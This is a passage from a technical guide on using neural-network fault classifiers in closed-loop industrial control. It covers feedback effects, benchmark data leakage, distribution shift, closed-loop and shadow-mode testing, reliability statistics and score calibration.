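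The standard model also assumes that the rates are constant, so a false alarm that has lasted a minute is as likely to end in the next second as one that has just begun. Li, Zhao and Yang (2008), in *Reliability Monitoring of Fault Tolerant Control Systems*, give a practical case where this assumption fails. Because most false alarms are short, their system accepts a new diagnosis only after it has stayed the same for a set number of cycles. This means the time between changes in the accepted diagnosis is no longer memoryless, so they replace the standard model with one that allows other distributions of that time. The same rule delays the return to "healthy", so a false alarm that gets through lasts at least as long as the wait. In the one-variable loop, a wait of three steps would let the deviation grow nearly sixfold before the normal controller came back.

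Li and colleagues also introduce the "hard deadline", the average time a machine can run on the wrong controller before it leaves its safe region. They estimate it by simulating many runs with random disturbances, and demonstrate the method on a model of an F-14 approaching an aircraft carrier. If the safe region of the one-variable loop ended at ten times the starting deviation, the deadline for a false alarm would be the fourth step.

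For neural classifiers, the most doubtful assumption is that error rates depend only on the true fault and the current diagnosis. In a closed loop, a classifier's chance of being wrong also changes with the control actions its diagnoses trigger.

### Feedback that hides the fault

When the one-variable loop is exactly on target, x and the command are both 0. The equation then gives the same next value whether b is 1 or 0.3, so a healthy actuator and a faulty one produce identical data, and no classifier could tell them apart. The more closely a machine holds its target, the harder it is to detect a weakened actuator from its data.

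*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) gives a similar example with two commands, where the fault halves the effect of the second. If the controller never uses the second command, the healthy and faulty systems behave alike. The paper's remedy is to choose commands within permitted limits that reveal the difference. *Reference Governor-Based Fault-Tolerant Constrained Control* (2021) applies this idea to a machine in steady operation by adding a small test signal while keeping the machine as close to its target as possible. In the one-variable loop, a test push of 0.1 would move x by 0.1 if the actuator were healthy and by 0.03 if it were faulty. The test disturbs production slightly, and measurement noise can hide the result if the push is too small.

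Feedback can also move a fault's signature from one variable to another. For example, a pump's controller may adjust the speed to keep the flow at a set value. When a partial blockage briefly lowers the flow, the controller raises the speed until the flow recovers. The lasting signs of the blockage are a higher speed and a higher motor current. A classifier that reads only the flow will miss the blockage, and one that reads only the current may report a motor fault. Giving the classifier the controller's commands as well as the sensor readings makes these mistakes less likely.

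In *Fault Identification for a Closed-Loop Control System*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with a deep neural network. They explain that feedback weakens a fault and also tends to spread it through the system, which makes different faults look more alike. Their network classifies a sliding window of readings instead of a single one. When N readings are added together, a steady difference between two faults grows N times, while independent random noise grows only by the square root of N. A window of 100 readings therefore makes the difference ten times larger relative to the noise, but it takes longer to collect.

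In simulations of a chemical process and a satellite's attitude control, a neural network identified faults better than methods based on distances or angles between sets of measurements. This result supports using a window of measurements when feedback weakens the signs of a fault, but it doesn't cover loops in which the network's diagnosis changes the controller.

### Actions that take the machine outside the training data

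A correct action can make the next diagnosis harder. If the controller halves the speed of a motor with a damaged bearing, the bearing knocks half as often and usually with less force. At half speed, the short windows in the bearing study by Pubalan and colleagues would cover less than a sixth of a turn of the shaft. Unless the training data include slow running, the classifier may label the bearing healthy because knocks are missing.

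False alarms expose a worse gap in the training data. To end a false alarm, the classifier has to recognise a healthy machine running on settings meant for a faulty one. The data seldom contain that combination, because nobody had a reason to run a healthy machine that way before the plant closed the loop. In the one-variable loop, the fault controller makes the healthy machine oscillate with growing amplitude, which never happens under the normal controller. The classifier may well label this pattern "faulty" and so prolong the false alarm, which would put r close to 1 in the burst calculation.

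So designers need recordings of every fault state under every controller the classifier can select, including combinations that occur only when the classifier is wrong. They may have to record the dangerous combinations on a simulator, and those recordings will be only as realistic as the simulator.

Controllers that are themselves neural networks have the same difficulty. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025) note in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* that faults can push a machine beyond the conditions its designers allowed for, and that controllers trained on data perform worse there. If one fault takes both the classifier and a learned controller outside their training data, each can push the other's input even further from what it was trained on.

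### Switching back and forth

Slowing a machine, like stopping it, can remove the symptom but leave the fault. Suppose a bearing vibrates at full speed but runs quietly at 60 percent. The classifier detects the fault, the controller slows the machine, the vibration falls, the classifier outputs "healthy", and the controller restores full speed. With a decision every 10 seconds, as on the invented pump, this cycle could repeat up to 180 times an hour. Each time, the machine accelerates again, which stresses the damaged bearing.

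Every label in that cycle describes the data reasonably well. The mistake is in the controller's program, which treats "no symptom at 60 percent speed" as "no fault at full speed".

Alternating between controllers can also destabilise a machine, even when each controller is stable on its own. For example, suppose a machine has two deviations, x and y. Under controller A, the next x is 2y and the next y is 0. Under controller B, the next x is 0 and the next y is 2x. Either controller alone brings both deviations to zero within two steps. But if the machine starts at x = 1 and y = 0 and the controllers alternate, beginning with B, then y is 2 after the first step and x is 4 after the second. The deviation quadruples every two steps. Testing each controller separately doesn't reveal this, so engineers have to test the switching too.

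*Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, by Adnan, Izadi and Chen, examines two common ways to reduce nuisance alarms, delay timers and deadbands (separate limits for raising and clearing an alarm). Both add detection delay. The reconfiguration method of Zakeri and Antsaklis works without identifying the fault. Their software uses the machine's commands and responses to estimate two numbers that indicate whether the feedback loop will stay stable, and it adjusts the controller when either falls below a threshold. It then stores the lowest value seen so far and makes a new adjustment only if the estimate drops below that, so an apparent recovery doesn't undo the adjustment.

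In one simulation, a delay in the machine's input grew to half a second over five seconds. The loop became unstable without the method but stayed under control with it. But because the method stores the worst value, one bad estimate can leave a healthy machine on altered settings until a person resets it. That is tolerable if the settings are safe for a healthy machine. The fault controller in the one-variable loop would not meet that condition, because keeping it in place after a false alarm makes the deviation grow.

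### One sensor that misleads both the controller and the classifier

If a temperature sensor reads 5 degrees too high, the controller cools the process until the reading matches the target, which leaves the real temperature 5 degrees too low. Because the reading now looks normal, a classifier that relies on the same sensor has no evidence of a fault.

A fault-tolerant controller can correct for such an error if it knows the size. *Fault-Tolerant Control Design in Scrubber Plant with Fault on Sensor Sensitivity* (2023) sets out the arithmetic. The measured value is the true value plus the sensor's error f, and the controller subtracts an estimate of that error, f̂, before comparing the result with its target. Once the controller has brought the corrected reading to the target,

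true value = target + f̂ − f.

If the estimate is exact, the two errors cancel. If the true error is 5 degrees and the estimate is 4, the process is only 1 degree off. If the sensor is healthy but the diagnosis reports an error of 5 degrees, the correction itself makes the process run 5 degrees too hot.

Aberkane and Kinnaert instead replace the suspect sensor's reading with a value calculated from the remaining sensors. Software computes this value even while the sensor is healthy, so that switching to it does not cause a jolt. But the calculation treats the other sensors as healthy, so if the diagnosis picks the wrong sensor, the controller discards a good reading and calculates its replacement partly from the bad one.

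Even after a correct diagnosis, switching from the sensor to a calculated value may not be justified. Control usually works less well with a calculated value than with a healthy sensor, so a slightly faulty sensor may still be the better choice. Aberkane and Kinnaert therefore choose the detection threshold that minimizes the expected control error between two maintenance visits, allowing for false alarms, delays and faults of various sizes. They demonstrate the method on a numerical example of a winding machine. It requires data on how often faults occur and how large they tend to be, and few plants have good figures for either.

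An independent measurement is a more direct defence. A second temperature sensor elsewhere would show the 5-degree gap at once, but it helps only if the controller doesn't average the two readings before the classifier receives them.

### Spread to connected machines

Machines in a plant share pipes, power and material, so an action on one changes conditions for the others. Zakeri and Antsaklis warn that faults in a tightly connected network can cascade and disrupt the whole network. A false alarm can also start a cascade, because the controller's response to it changes conditions for neighbouring machines.

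Suppose instead that three pumps feed one pipe, each at 80 percent of its capacity, and a false alarm stops one of them. The other two would each need to run at 120 percent to maintain the flow, so they run at their limit, and their current and vibration rise. Their classifiers may then report faults, this time in response to real strain. If the controllers stop those pumps too, the original false alarm will have shut off the entire supply.

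With enough spare capacity, a group of pumps can tolerate one unnecessary stop. If four pumps carried the same flow at 60 percent of capacity each, stopping one would raise the other three to 80 percent, but stopping a second would overload the remaining two. A plant could therefore let the classifiers stop only one pump in the group automatically and require an operator's approval for the next. A controller that monitors the whole group has to enforce this limit, because a classifier attached to one pump has no information about the others.

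Using identical classifiers adds a further risk. If all four pumps use the same trained network, and a change in water temperature alters their vibration in the same way, all four can give false alarms together. Four simultaneous false alarms are then far more likely than if the errors were independent.

A classifier can also report a fault in the wrong machine when a disturbance spreads from one machine to another. If a worn feeder delivers material unevenly, the mill downstream vibrates, and the mill's classifier may report a mill fault. Slowing the mill in response causes material to pile up in front of it, while the feeder keeps wearing.

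### Recovery with learned controllers

A neural network can also help a machine recover from a fault by adjusting the commands. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (Emami, Castaldi and Banazadeh, 2022) describes the longest practical test, a programme that NASA and Boeing ran on a modified F-15B jet from 1999 to 2009. In its second phase, a neural network that learned during flight changed the control commands directly, without needing a fault label.

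In the flights from 2006 to 2008, the network generally improved pitch control considerably when the aircraft had structural damage. With faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement to a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation in roll, where the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. A modified design did significantly better in 2009. Emami and colleagues report that the programme left serious concerns about the complexity of such controllers and their unpredictable behaviour under unexpected faults. These flight tests are stronger evidence than a simulation because the aircraft flew with the network in the control loop.

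More recent designs try to make the learning easier to control. Taheri and colleagues used simulated faults and disturbances to train a six-layer network that adds corrections to an ordinary controller. Only one layer keeps learning during operation. To choose that layer, they made small random changes to each layer in turn and measured in simulation how the changes affected the control error. They proved, under stated assumptions, that the error shrinks exponentially until it falls within a fixed bound and stays there. The proof requires every damaged actuator to keep some of its strength, so it doesn't cover complete failure.

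The design works without a diagnosis, but the ordinary controller can also use an estimate of how much strength each actuator has lost to match its response to the damage. If the classifier reports only "weak actuator", the designer must assume one severity for all cases. In the one-variable loop, suppose the controller uses u = −(0.9/b̂)x, where b̂ is its estimate of the actuator's strength. The loop is stable whenever b̂ is between about 0.41 and 4.5 times the true strength. A mild false alarm, with b̂ = 0.5 on a healthy actuator, gives a factor of −0.6 and does no lasting harm. A severe one, with b̂ = 0.3, gives the unstable −1.8 again.

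Taheri and colleagues prove a related result for their own controller. An estimate lowers the bound on the error if it is accurate enough, and the accuracy required depends on how severe the fault is. In symbols, the bound falls if

κΔ < β,

where Δ is the largest error in the estimated strengths, κ is the largest value of 1 divided by an estimated strength, and β is the largest true loss of strength. Underestimating an actuator's remaining strength therefore counts against the controller twice, since it increases both Δ and κ.

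A simulation tested how inaccurate fault estimates affect the control of a spacecraft that turns using four spinning wheels. When one wheel lost 50 percent of its effect, giving the controller an estimate of 40 percent improved control. When another lost 75 percent, an estimate of 45 percent made control worse.

The figures for the second result appear to satisfy the condition. The largest error in estimated strength is 0.30 and the lowest estimated strength is 0.55, and 0.30 divided by 0.55 is about 0.55, which is less than the true loss of 0.75. The second result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns the upper limit on the error, and the actual error can rise while that limit falls. A tighter bound is therefore not enough for an engineer to decide whether to pass a severity estimate to the controller. The decision also needs closed-loop tests with estimates as wrong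 as the diagnosis is likely to produce.

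## Testing the classifier before it acts

Anyone who lets a classifier control a machine has to know how often its diagnosis will be wrong. Published studies of bearing classifiers usually report very few errors. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models for bearing fault*, looked at 18 papers from 2025, and 17 of them reported scores of 97 percent or more. Eight of the 18 split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, and one gave no details. None described a test on bearings that were missing from the training data.

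Accuracy can also be high because faults are rare. The invented pump has one fault a year, which lasts 12 of the year's about 3.15 million windows. A classifier that always output "healthy" would be right on 99.9996 percent of windows and would miss every fault.

### How training data get into the test

A test should measure how a classifier handles new data, so the test windows have to be new. If they aren't, data leakage raises the score through a link between training and test data that won't exist in service.

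The simplest leak between training and test data comes from cutting one recording into overlapping windows. In the study by Pubalan and colleagues, each window shares 200 of its 500 readings with the next. Shuffling such windows and putting 80 percent in the training set would leave about 96 percent of the test windows overlapping with at least one training window. Removing the overlap doesn't eliminate the leak, because two windows from the same ten seconds still share the same sensor mounting, temperature and background hum.

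Using the same bearing for training and testing can also cause a leak. In the Case Western Reserve University data, which Pubalan and colleagues used, the experimenters recorded each damaged bearing at several motor loads, from 0 to 3 horsepower. Later researchers often trained a network at one load and tested it at another, which they regarded as a hard test. Hendriks, Dumond and Knox (2022), in *Towards better benchmarking using the CWRU bearing fault dataset*, objected that the training and test sets then contained the same physical bearings. A network can score well on such a test by recognising individual bearings, but that won't help in a plant, where the next bearing to fail will be one it hasn't seen.

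Hendriks and colleagues proposed training and testing on separate sets of bearings. They could split the bearings by fault size, since each combination of fault type and size in these data comes from a different bearing. According to Vieira and colleagues, accuracy fell from near 100 percent to around 40 to 60 percent in this study and three others.

The healthy recordings are harder to split into training and test sets. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (2024) points out that the data contain only one healthy configuration, a single pair of bearings, so any split of it leaks information from the training set into the test set. Vieira and colleagues partly avoided this. Every faulty bearing ran with a healthy one at the other end of the motor, so they trained on the healthy bearing at one end and tested on the healthy bearing at the other.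 That still leaves only two healthy bearings, far too few to estimate how often a classifier would give false alarms on healthy machines in general.

The fourteen-class network from the first section is also difficult to test on unseen bearings. Its data usually include only one bearing for each kind and size of fault at a given end of the motor, so each label nearly identifies a single bearing. Holding that bearing back for the test would leave its class with no training data.

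These splits are common. One earlier review, which Vieira and colleagues cite, found that 40 of 41 papers using the Case Western data had designs open to this bias. Another found that only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 used rigorous splits.

### One network, two test sets

Splitting by bearing also leaves fewer bearings to train on, which could by itself lower the score in the before-and-after comparisons. To control for this, Vieira and colleagues trained each network once and changed only the test set.

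The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen window with the fault gets a higher score than a randomly chosen window without it. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect ranking gives 100. The results below are averaged over the fault types, and the ranges cover three ways of presenting the signal to the network.

| Data | New bearings | Same bearings, different recordings | Later part of the same recordings |
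|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western | 63–64% | about 100% | 100% |
| Paderborn University | 54–77% | 87–92% | 99–100% |
| University of Ottawa | 87–90% | 90–94% | about 100% |

The middle column covers recordings at a different load or operating condition, except in the Ottawa data, where it includes more severe damage to the same bearings. Each row uses the same network throughout, so a lack of training data can't explain the gaps.

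The Case Western experiment was extreme because each network trained on just three recordings. With more training bearings and tuned settings, the best neural network reached about 75 percent on the Case Western data, 80 on Paderborn and 93 on Ottawa. A random forest, an older method that combines many decision trees, beat the network on Case Western with 85 percent. Testing on bearings kept out of training can therefore still give good scores, but it can change which method looks best.

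Vieira and colleagues illustrate this in the same paper with synthetic data on which no classifier could exceed 90.3 percent accuracy on new bearings. With leakage, a simple linear classifier scored above that limit and looked better than a small decision tree. But the tree did better on new bearings once the training data covered at least four bearings.

However, a few studies of the Paderborn data appear to have used different bearings for training and testing and still reported high accuracy. These include the original study, which reported 98.3 percent. Vieira and colleagues couldn't reproduce those results, and the disagreement is unresolved.

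For a controller, the error rates at a chosen setting matter more than an average over all settings. Vieira and colleagues set each Ottawa detector to catch 90 percent of windows with its fault. At those settings, the detector for inner-ring damage also reported that fault in 6.5 percent of other windows, and the detector for damage to the cage, the part that keeps the balls apart, did so in 46 percent. Those other windows include different faults as well as healthy bearings. If the invented pump's classifier gave false alarms on 6.5 percent of healthy windows, it would produce about 560 false alarms a day instead of 8.6.

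### Changed conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it meets in use. In 2026, Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, in *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis*, measured six kinds of it on the Case Western and Paderborn data. They assigned whole recordings to training or testing before cutting any windows, and scored each class with

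F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of windows correctly given the label, FP the number wrongly given it, and FN the number that should have been given it but weren't. Macro-F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. If all classes are equally common, random guessing gives a macro-F1 of 1 divided by the number of classes.

| What changed between training and test | Best neural network | Best older method | Guessing |
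|---|---|---|---|
| Load, with a slight change of speed | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Operating condition, including a much lower speed | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Larger faults than in training | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Artificial damage to natural damage | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Recording rate, 12,000 to 48,000 readings a second | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Bearings absent from training | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.25 |

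The perfect score for a changed load comes from an easy test. The motor turned at 1,730 revolutions a minute in the test and at 1,750 or more in training, and the bearings were the same. In the second row the bearings were also the same, but the speed fell from 1,500 to 900 revolutions a minute and the score nearly halved. A controller causes the same shift when it slows a machine to 60 percent of its original speed, so this row matters most to anyone planning to reduce speed automatically.

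An engineer could avoid the recording-rate problem simply by converting the signals to a common rate first. Knap and colleagues deliberately left the signals as recorded, so a test window with the same number of samples covered only a quarter of the time. Their result shows what could happen if a fitter replaced a data recorder with a faster one and nobody adjusted the classifier.

The score for new bearings is rough because the test held back only four, one for each class, so a single unusual bearing could change it a lot. Its direction agrees with the results of Vieira and colleagues. In the test of natural damage, the classifier was trained on artificial faults, like many laboratory faults, whereas bearings in a plant wear out naturally.

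Training the same network again from a different random start changed some scores by up to 5 percentage points. A plant therefore has to test the exact trained network it will install, even if another network of the same design has already tested well.

None of these experiments moved a classifier to a different machine. Lee and colleagues report that models trained on one machine, production line or factory often perform poorly on another, partly because the new site has few labelled examples. Most plants would face this problem if they bought a ready-trained classifier.

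Rare faults are also difficult because there may be no more bearings with the fault to record. Vieira and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of training bearings even when the total amount of training stayed the same, so more recordings of the same few bearings are a poor substitute for new ones. The Paderborn data include only three naturally damaged bearings with faults on both rings, and Vieira and colleagues left them out because any result would have been unreliable. Their published scores for those data therefore don't cover that fault.

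### Faults absent from training

Vieira and colleagues tested random forests on a mild case of a fault outside the classifier's list, using data from Hanoi University of Science and Technology. They trained the forests on healthy bearings and bearings with one fault, then tested them on bearings with two faults. The version that had to choose one label could only call such a bearing healthy or report one of its faults.

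Another version used a separate yes-or-no detector for each fault, so it could report two faults together without having trained on the pair. It sometimes did, most successfully for inner-ring and ball damage. Its average AUROC was about 75 percent, compared with 80.5 percent when the training data included double faults. However, it had trained on each fault in these pairs individually. If the vibration comes from a fault that no detector covers, such as a loose foundation, every detector may output "no". Vieira and colleagues warn that this result means only that no known fault is present.

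Engineers can add a check for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest version refuses to diagnose when the highest softmax score is low, but it can fail badly. Suppose the raw outputs for three classes are 2, 0 and 0, which gives a highest score of 0.79. If a faulty amplifier triples the signal, a simple network without constant terms triples its raw outputs to 6, 0 and 0. The highest score rises to 0.995, so the fault makes the classifier more confident.

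A second method measures distance. The layer before the last turns each window into a list of numbers, h. From the training windows, engineers calculate the average list μ and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers vary together. They flag a new window when

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

exceeds a limit. This is the squared distance from the average, scaled so that a deviation counts for more in a direction where the training data hardly vary. Other designs train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar windows, and flag those that it rebuilds poorly, or train several classifiers and flag the windows on which they disagree.

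All of these checks can miss a new fault that resembles a known condition, and they can flag harmless data that is merely unfamiliar. A check that passes 99 percent of familiar healthy windows would still raise about 86 flags a day on the hypothetical pump. A new bearing may also look unfamiliar just because it is new. In the Case Western experiments, the network's internal numbers were similar across recordings of the same bearing but inconsistent between bearings, so a distance check on that network might flag every replacement.

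Neither Vieira and colleagues nor Knap and colleagues tested a check of this kind, so their results don't give its failure rate. A plant can estimate that rate by leaving one known fault out of training, setting the limit to give a tolerable number of flags per hour, and counting how many windows of the omitted fault the check fails to flag. It then repeats this for each known fault. The estimate may still be too low, because the omitted faults are ones that somebody had already thought of and recorded.

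### Setting up a fair test

The split between training and test data should match how the plant will use the classifier. If fitters will replace bearings on the same pump, the test set needs bearings that are absent from the training data. If the company will install the classifier on other pumps, the test set needs whole pumps that are absent from the training data. Vieira and colleagues add that a sensor can pick up vibration from a neighbouring bearing, so when a full split by machine isn't possible, they recommend keeping data from nearby sensors on the same side of the split.

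Testers also have to keep all the data from one failure, from the first symptom to the repair, in either the training set or the test set. Engineers should choose the network's settings and calculate any scaling of the signals without using the test data, and create altered copies of windows only after the split. Even then, if every faulty recording contains electrical interference that the healthy ones lack, a classifier can score well by detecting the interference instead of the fault. Recording both kinds with the same equipment on the same days makes this less likely.

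Two counts should replace accuracy as the measure of the classifier's performance. The first is the number of false alarms per operating hour (0.36 for the hypothetical pump), recorded along with how long each alarm lasts.

The second is the delay in detecting each fault, measured from the fault's start. Any fault not detected by the deadline counts as missed. On the invented pump, the deadline for the switch command is 100 seconds. If the classifier detects nine faults in 10 seconds each and a tenth in 110, the average delay is only 20 seconds, but the standby still starts too late for one fault in ten. Natural faults rarely have an exact starting time, so testers need to cause some faults deliberately, for example by closing a valve at a known moment.

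Next, testers should deliberately corrupt the sensor data. They can freeze a reading, add a slow drift, double the signal, swap two channels or remove one, and record the classifier's label each time. Testing a dead vibration sensor is particularly important because its flat signal contains no knocks, so the classifier may label the pump healthy for as long as the sensor stays dead. Knap and colleagues list sensor ageing, missing channels and slow drift among the conditions that their benchmark doesn't yet cover.

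### Simulating the closed loop

Recorded data can't show how a machine would have responded to the classifier's actions. If the classifier would have slowed a pump at noon, the recording still shows the pump running at full speed a minute later. Testers therefore need to connect the actual classifier and controller program to a simulated machine that responds to commands.

In a basic run, the simulated pump starts healthy, a fault begins at a known time, and the controller acts on whatever label it receives. The tester checks whether the flow continued and which label the classifier gave after the action. Other runs should include a standby pump that fails to start, and a second fault that begins during the switch.

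The tester should also force wrong labels. For example, after forcing a false alarm, the tester returns control to the classifier and checks whether it goes back to "healthy" while the machine is still recovering. If it doesn't, a brief error can become permanent, and the tester could not have discovered this from recordings of normal operation.

The simulated clock has to keep running while the classifier calculates, but in the NAMAC reactor tests it did not. If the plant's own controller hardware is connected to the simulator, the test includes the real delays of that hardware and of the network between the two.

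The simulator is the weak point. Flow and temperature follow fairly simple equations, but the vibration of a worn bearing in a particular housing is much harder to reproduce. The drop in scores between artificial and natural damage is a reason to distrust simulated faults. One answer is a test rig that runs a real pump with a damaged bearing in a closed loop of pipe, where a loss of flow harms nothing. The rig costs more per run, so it suits the cases that the simulator reproduces least convincingly.

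### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the classifier runs on live data but cannot act, and software records what it would have done. For every decision, the log should hold the window, the scores, the label, the intended command and the version of the network. It should also show whether the standby was available, since the controller's own rules might have blocked the command.

A month of shadow mode on the invented pump would produce about 260 false alarms, plenty to estimate the false-alarm rate. The chance of at least one real fault in that month is only about 8 percent, so shadow mode on a single pump can test almost nothing about missed faults. On 100 such pumps, about eight faults would occur in a month.

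Operators shouldn't see the classifier's output during the trial. If they slow the pump because of a label, the classifier is already influencing the machine, and the log no longer shows what would have happened without it. Someone also has to check afterwards whether the labels were correct. An uninvestigated fault report might be a false alarm or the first sign of real damage, and a fault that both the classifier and the staff miss is never counted. Fitters can catch more of these missed faults by inspecting some of the machines that the classifier called healthy.

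Like recorded data, shadow mode can't show how the machine would respond to the classifier's actions, because those actions are never carried out. A sensible first live stage on the invented pump is to let the classifier start the standby pump but take no other action. A false alarm then causes an unnecessary start and some wear. This stage also gives the plant its first real data on what the classifier reports after it acts.

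### What a clean record proves

Suppose a classifier has handled n faults in time and missed none. If its true probability of missing a fault is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below p, the tester needs enough faults to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

To support a claim of fewer than 1 miss in 100 faults, the classifier must catch 299 faults with no misses. For 1 in 1,000, it must catch 2,995. If each pump has one fault a year, a fleet of 100 pumps would take about 3 years to produce enough faults for the first claim and 30 years for the second. A single pump would take 299 years for the first. One miss raises the requirement for 1 in 100 from 299 faults to 473. If engineers retrain the classifier to correct the miss, they have a new classifier and strictly have to restart the count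 from zero.

The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and representative of those to come. Thirty windows from one failing bearing count as one fault. Vieira and colleagues noticed this in their results, where up to 240 test segments came from only 24 recordings and many received nearly the same score. Faults in pumps with bearings from the same bad batch aren't fully independent either.

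The mix of faults in the test matters too. If one fault in ten is a bearing failure, 299 faults include about 30 bearing failures. Detecting all 30 supports only the claim that the classifier misses fewer than about 1 in 10 bearing failures, even though detecting all 299 faults supports the claim that it misses fewer than 1 in 100 faults overall.

The rate of false alarms is far easier to bound, because every hour of healthy operation provides evidence. After T hours without a false alarm, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is about 3/T per hour. To show that unnecessary switches happen less than once a month, one pump must run for about three months without a false alarm. A hundred pumps could collect those hours in a day, but they would all have the same weather, so a longer trial would still be wise.

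### The limits of testing, and three replies

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini set out the classic argument about the limits of testing in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours, a target from passenger aircraft. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any test programme can run.

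Their argument also covers what a good record is worth. Assume no prior knowledge about the failure rate, so that every value is equally plausible at the start. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of surviving a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, that probability is one half, so ten years without a failure justify only 50% confidence in ten more. Anyone who claims much more than this after a feasible test must have believed most of it before the test, for other reasons.

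A cooling-water pump doesn't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, so the argument is less restrictive here. A large fleet can provide enough data to support a claim of 1 in 100, but supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take 100 pumps longer than most plants keep the same equipment and software.

The faults can also be simulated. Running 2,995 simulated faults of 120 seconds each takes just over four days on one computer, even if the simulation runs no faster than the real machine. But the result applies only to faults like the simulated ones. If 2 percent of real faults are of a kind that the simulator can't produce, and the classifier misses them all, its miss probability on real faults is at least 2 percent, however many simulated runs it passes.

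Pooling data from a larger fleet shortens the wait in proportion, so 1,000 pumps would collect 2,995 faults in about three years. This works if the pumps are similar and all run the same unchanged version of the classifier. Suppliers who retrain every few months would never collect enough faults on one version. Testing each new version on recordings of old faults is worthwhile, but those recordings are no longer independent evidence once engineers have used them to improve the network.

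The remaining reply is to count evidence from before the trial, such as the record of a similar classifier or an understanding of why the fault produces its signal. In one common statistical model, such evidence acts like extra faults handled without a miss. If it counts as 200 of them, the trial needs only 99 more to support a claim that the classifier misses at most 1 fault in 100. Littlewood and Strigini judged that evidence of this kind could add only modestly to what testing shows. The engineers also have to justify the figure of 200 in the assurance case, the written argument that the system is safe enough. This is difficult because a record from other bearings at another speed may count for very little, given how far the scores fell in the experiments above.

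The classifier can also be less reliable if a separate safeguard catches the same fault. If the two fail independently, a miss probability of about 1 in 32 for each gives roughly 1 in 1,000 for the pair. Testing each to the 1-in-32 level takes 95 faults without a miss, instead of the 2,995 needed to test the classifier alone to 1 in 1,000, but engineers also need evidence that the two fail independently.

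## Setting the rule that turns scores into actions

A classifier's label is the class with the highest score, but the controller need not act on it. A decision rule turns the scores into commands, and engineers can change that rule without retraining the network. In the hypothetical pump example, changing the rule can cut false switches from thousands a year to one in 300 years, but only to several hundred a year if the designers misjudge how the errors occur.

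### Why the highest score is a poor trigger

Suppose the scores for one window are 0.40 for "healthy", 0.35 for "failing bearing" and 0.25 for "blockage". The label is "healthy", although the two fault scores add up to a 60 percent probability of some fault.

With only two classes, choosing the class with the higher score means acting when the fault score passes 0.5. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy and so use this threshold implicitly. It suits a machine on which a false alarm and a missed fault are equally harmful. When one error is more harmful than the other, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

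Choosing a better threshold than 0.5 only helps if the scores behave like probabilities.

### Checking and correcting the scores

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that, for example, one in five of the windows with a fault score of 0.2 comes from a faulty machine. Softmax does not ensure this, and *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities* (2026) notes that modern deep networks are often miscalibrated.

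To check calibration, engineers sort test windows into groups by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its windows that were really faulty. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram. The usual summary is the expected calibration error,

ECE = sum over groups of (n_k / N) × |f_k − s_k|,

where n_k of the N windows fall into group k, f_k is the share of them that are faulty and s_k is their average score.

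This average can hide the errors that matter to a controller. Suppose the invented pump's false alarms all have a fault score of 0.95 and its other healthy windows score close to 0. The false alarms are a thousandth of all windows, so they add only about 0.001 to the ECE. The ECE looks excellent even though almost every score of 0.95 is wrong. Engineers should therefore check the high-score groups separately. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) lists other weaknesses, including that a low ECE doesn't imply high accuracy. A classifier that gave every window the pump's average fault rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell faulty windows from healthy ones.

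The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a number T before the softmax. For raw outputs of 4, 0 and 0, the highest score is 0.96, and setting T = 2 lowers it to 0.79. Engineers choose the T that makes the scores best fit a set of labelled windows kept out of training. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Platt scaling instead fits an S-shaped curve from scores to frequencies, and isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls. More flexible curves need more labelled faults.

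### Scores from balanced training data

Faults are rare, so researchers often train classifiers on equal numbers of windows from each condition. Baddou, Dadda and Rzine (2026), in *Towards a Resilience-Oriented Framework for Fault Diagnosis Under Varying Operating Conditions*, took 800 windows for each of four bearing conditions, only one of them healthy, so three-quarters of the windows came from damaged bearings. A network trained on such a mixture gives scores that suit machinery in which faults are common.

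Elkan gives the correction for a new base rate, the share of cases that are truly faulty. It is easiest to write in odds, where a probability p has odds of p / (1 − p):

odds in service = odds from the classifier × (fault odds in service / fault odds in training).

On the invented pump, 12 of the year's 3,153,600 windows are faulty, which gives fault odds of 3.8 in a million. If the network was trained on equal numbers of healthy and faulty windows, the training odds were 1. A fault score of 0.99 has odds of 99, which the correction turns into a fault probability of about 0.04 percent. The formula assumes that healthy and faulty windows look the same in service as in training, and that only their proportions differ.

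*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the evidence on balancing, including SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. According to the review, a 2022 study of logistic regression found that models trained with SMOTE or simpler kinds of balancing strongly overestimated the rare class's probability, and traded off the two kinds of error no better than moving the threshold did. None of the 71 experimental papers in the review's collection reported a calibration measure. In medicine, *Tipping the Balance* (2026) likewise concludes that adjusting the threshold of a calibrated model can achieve many of the benefits credited to balancing.

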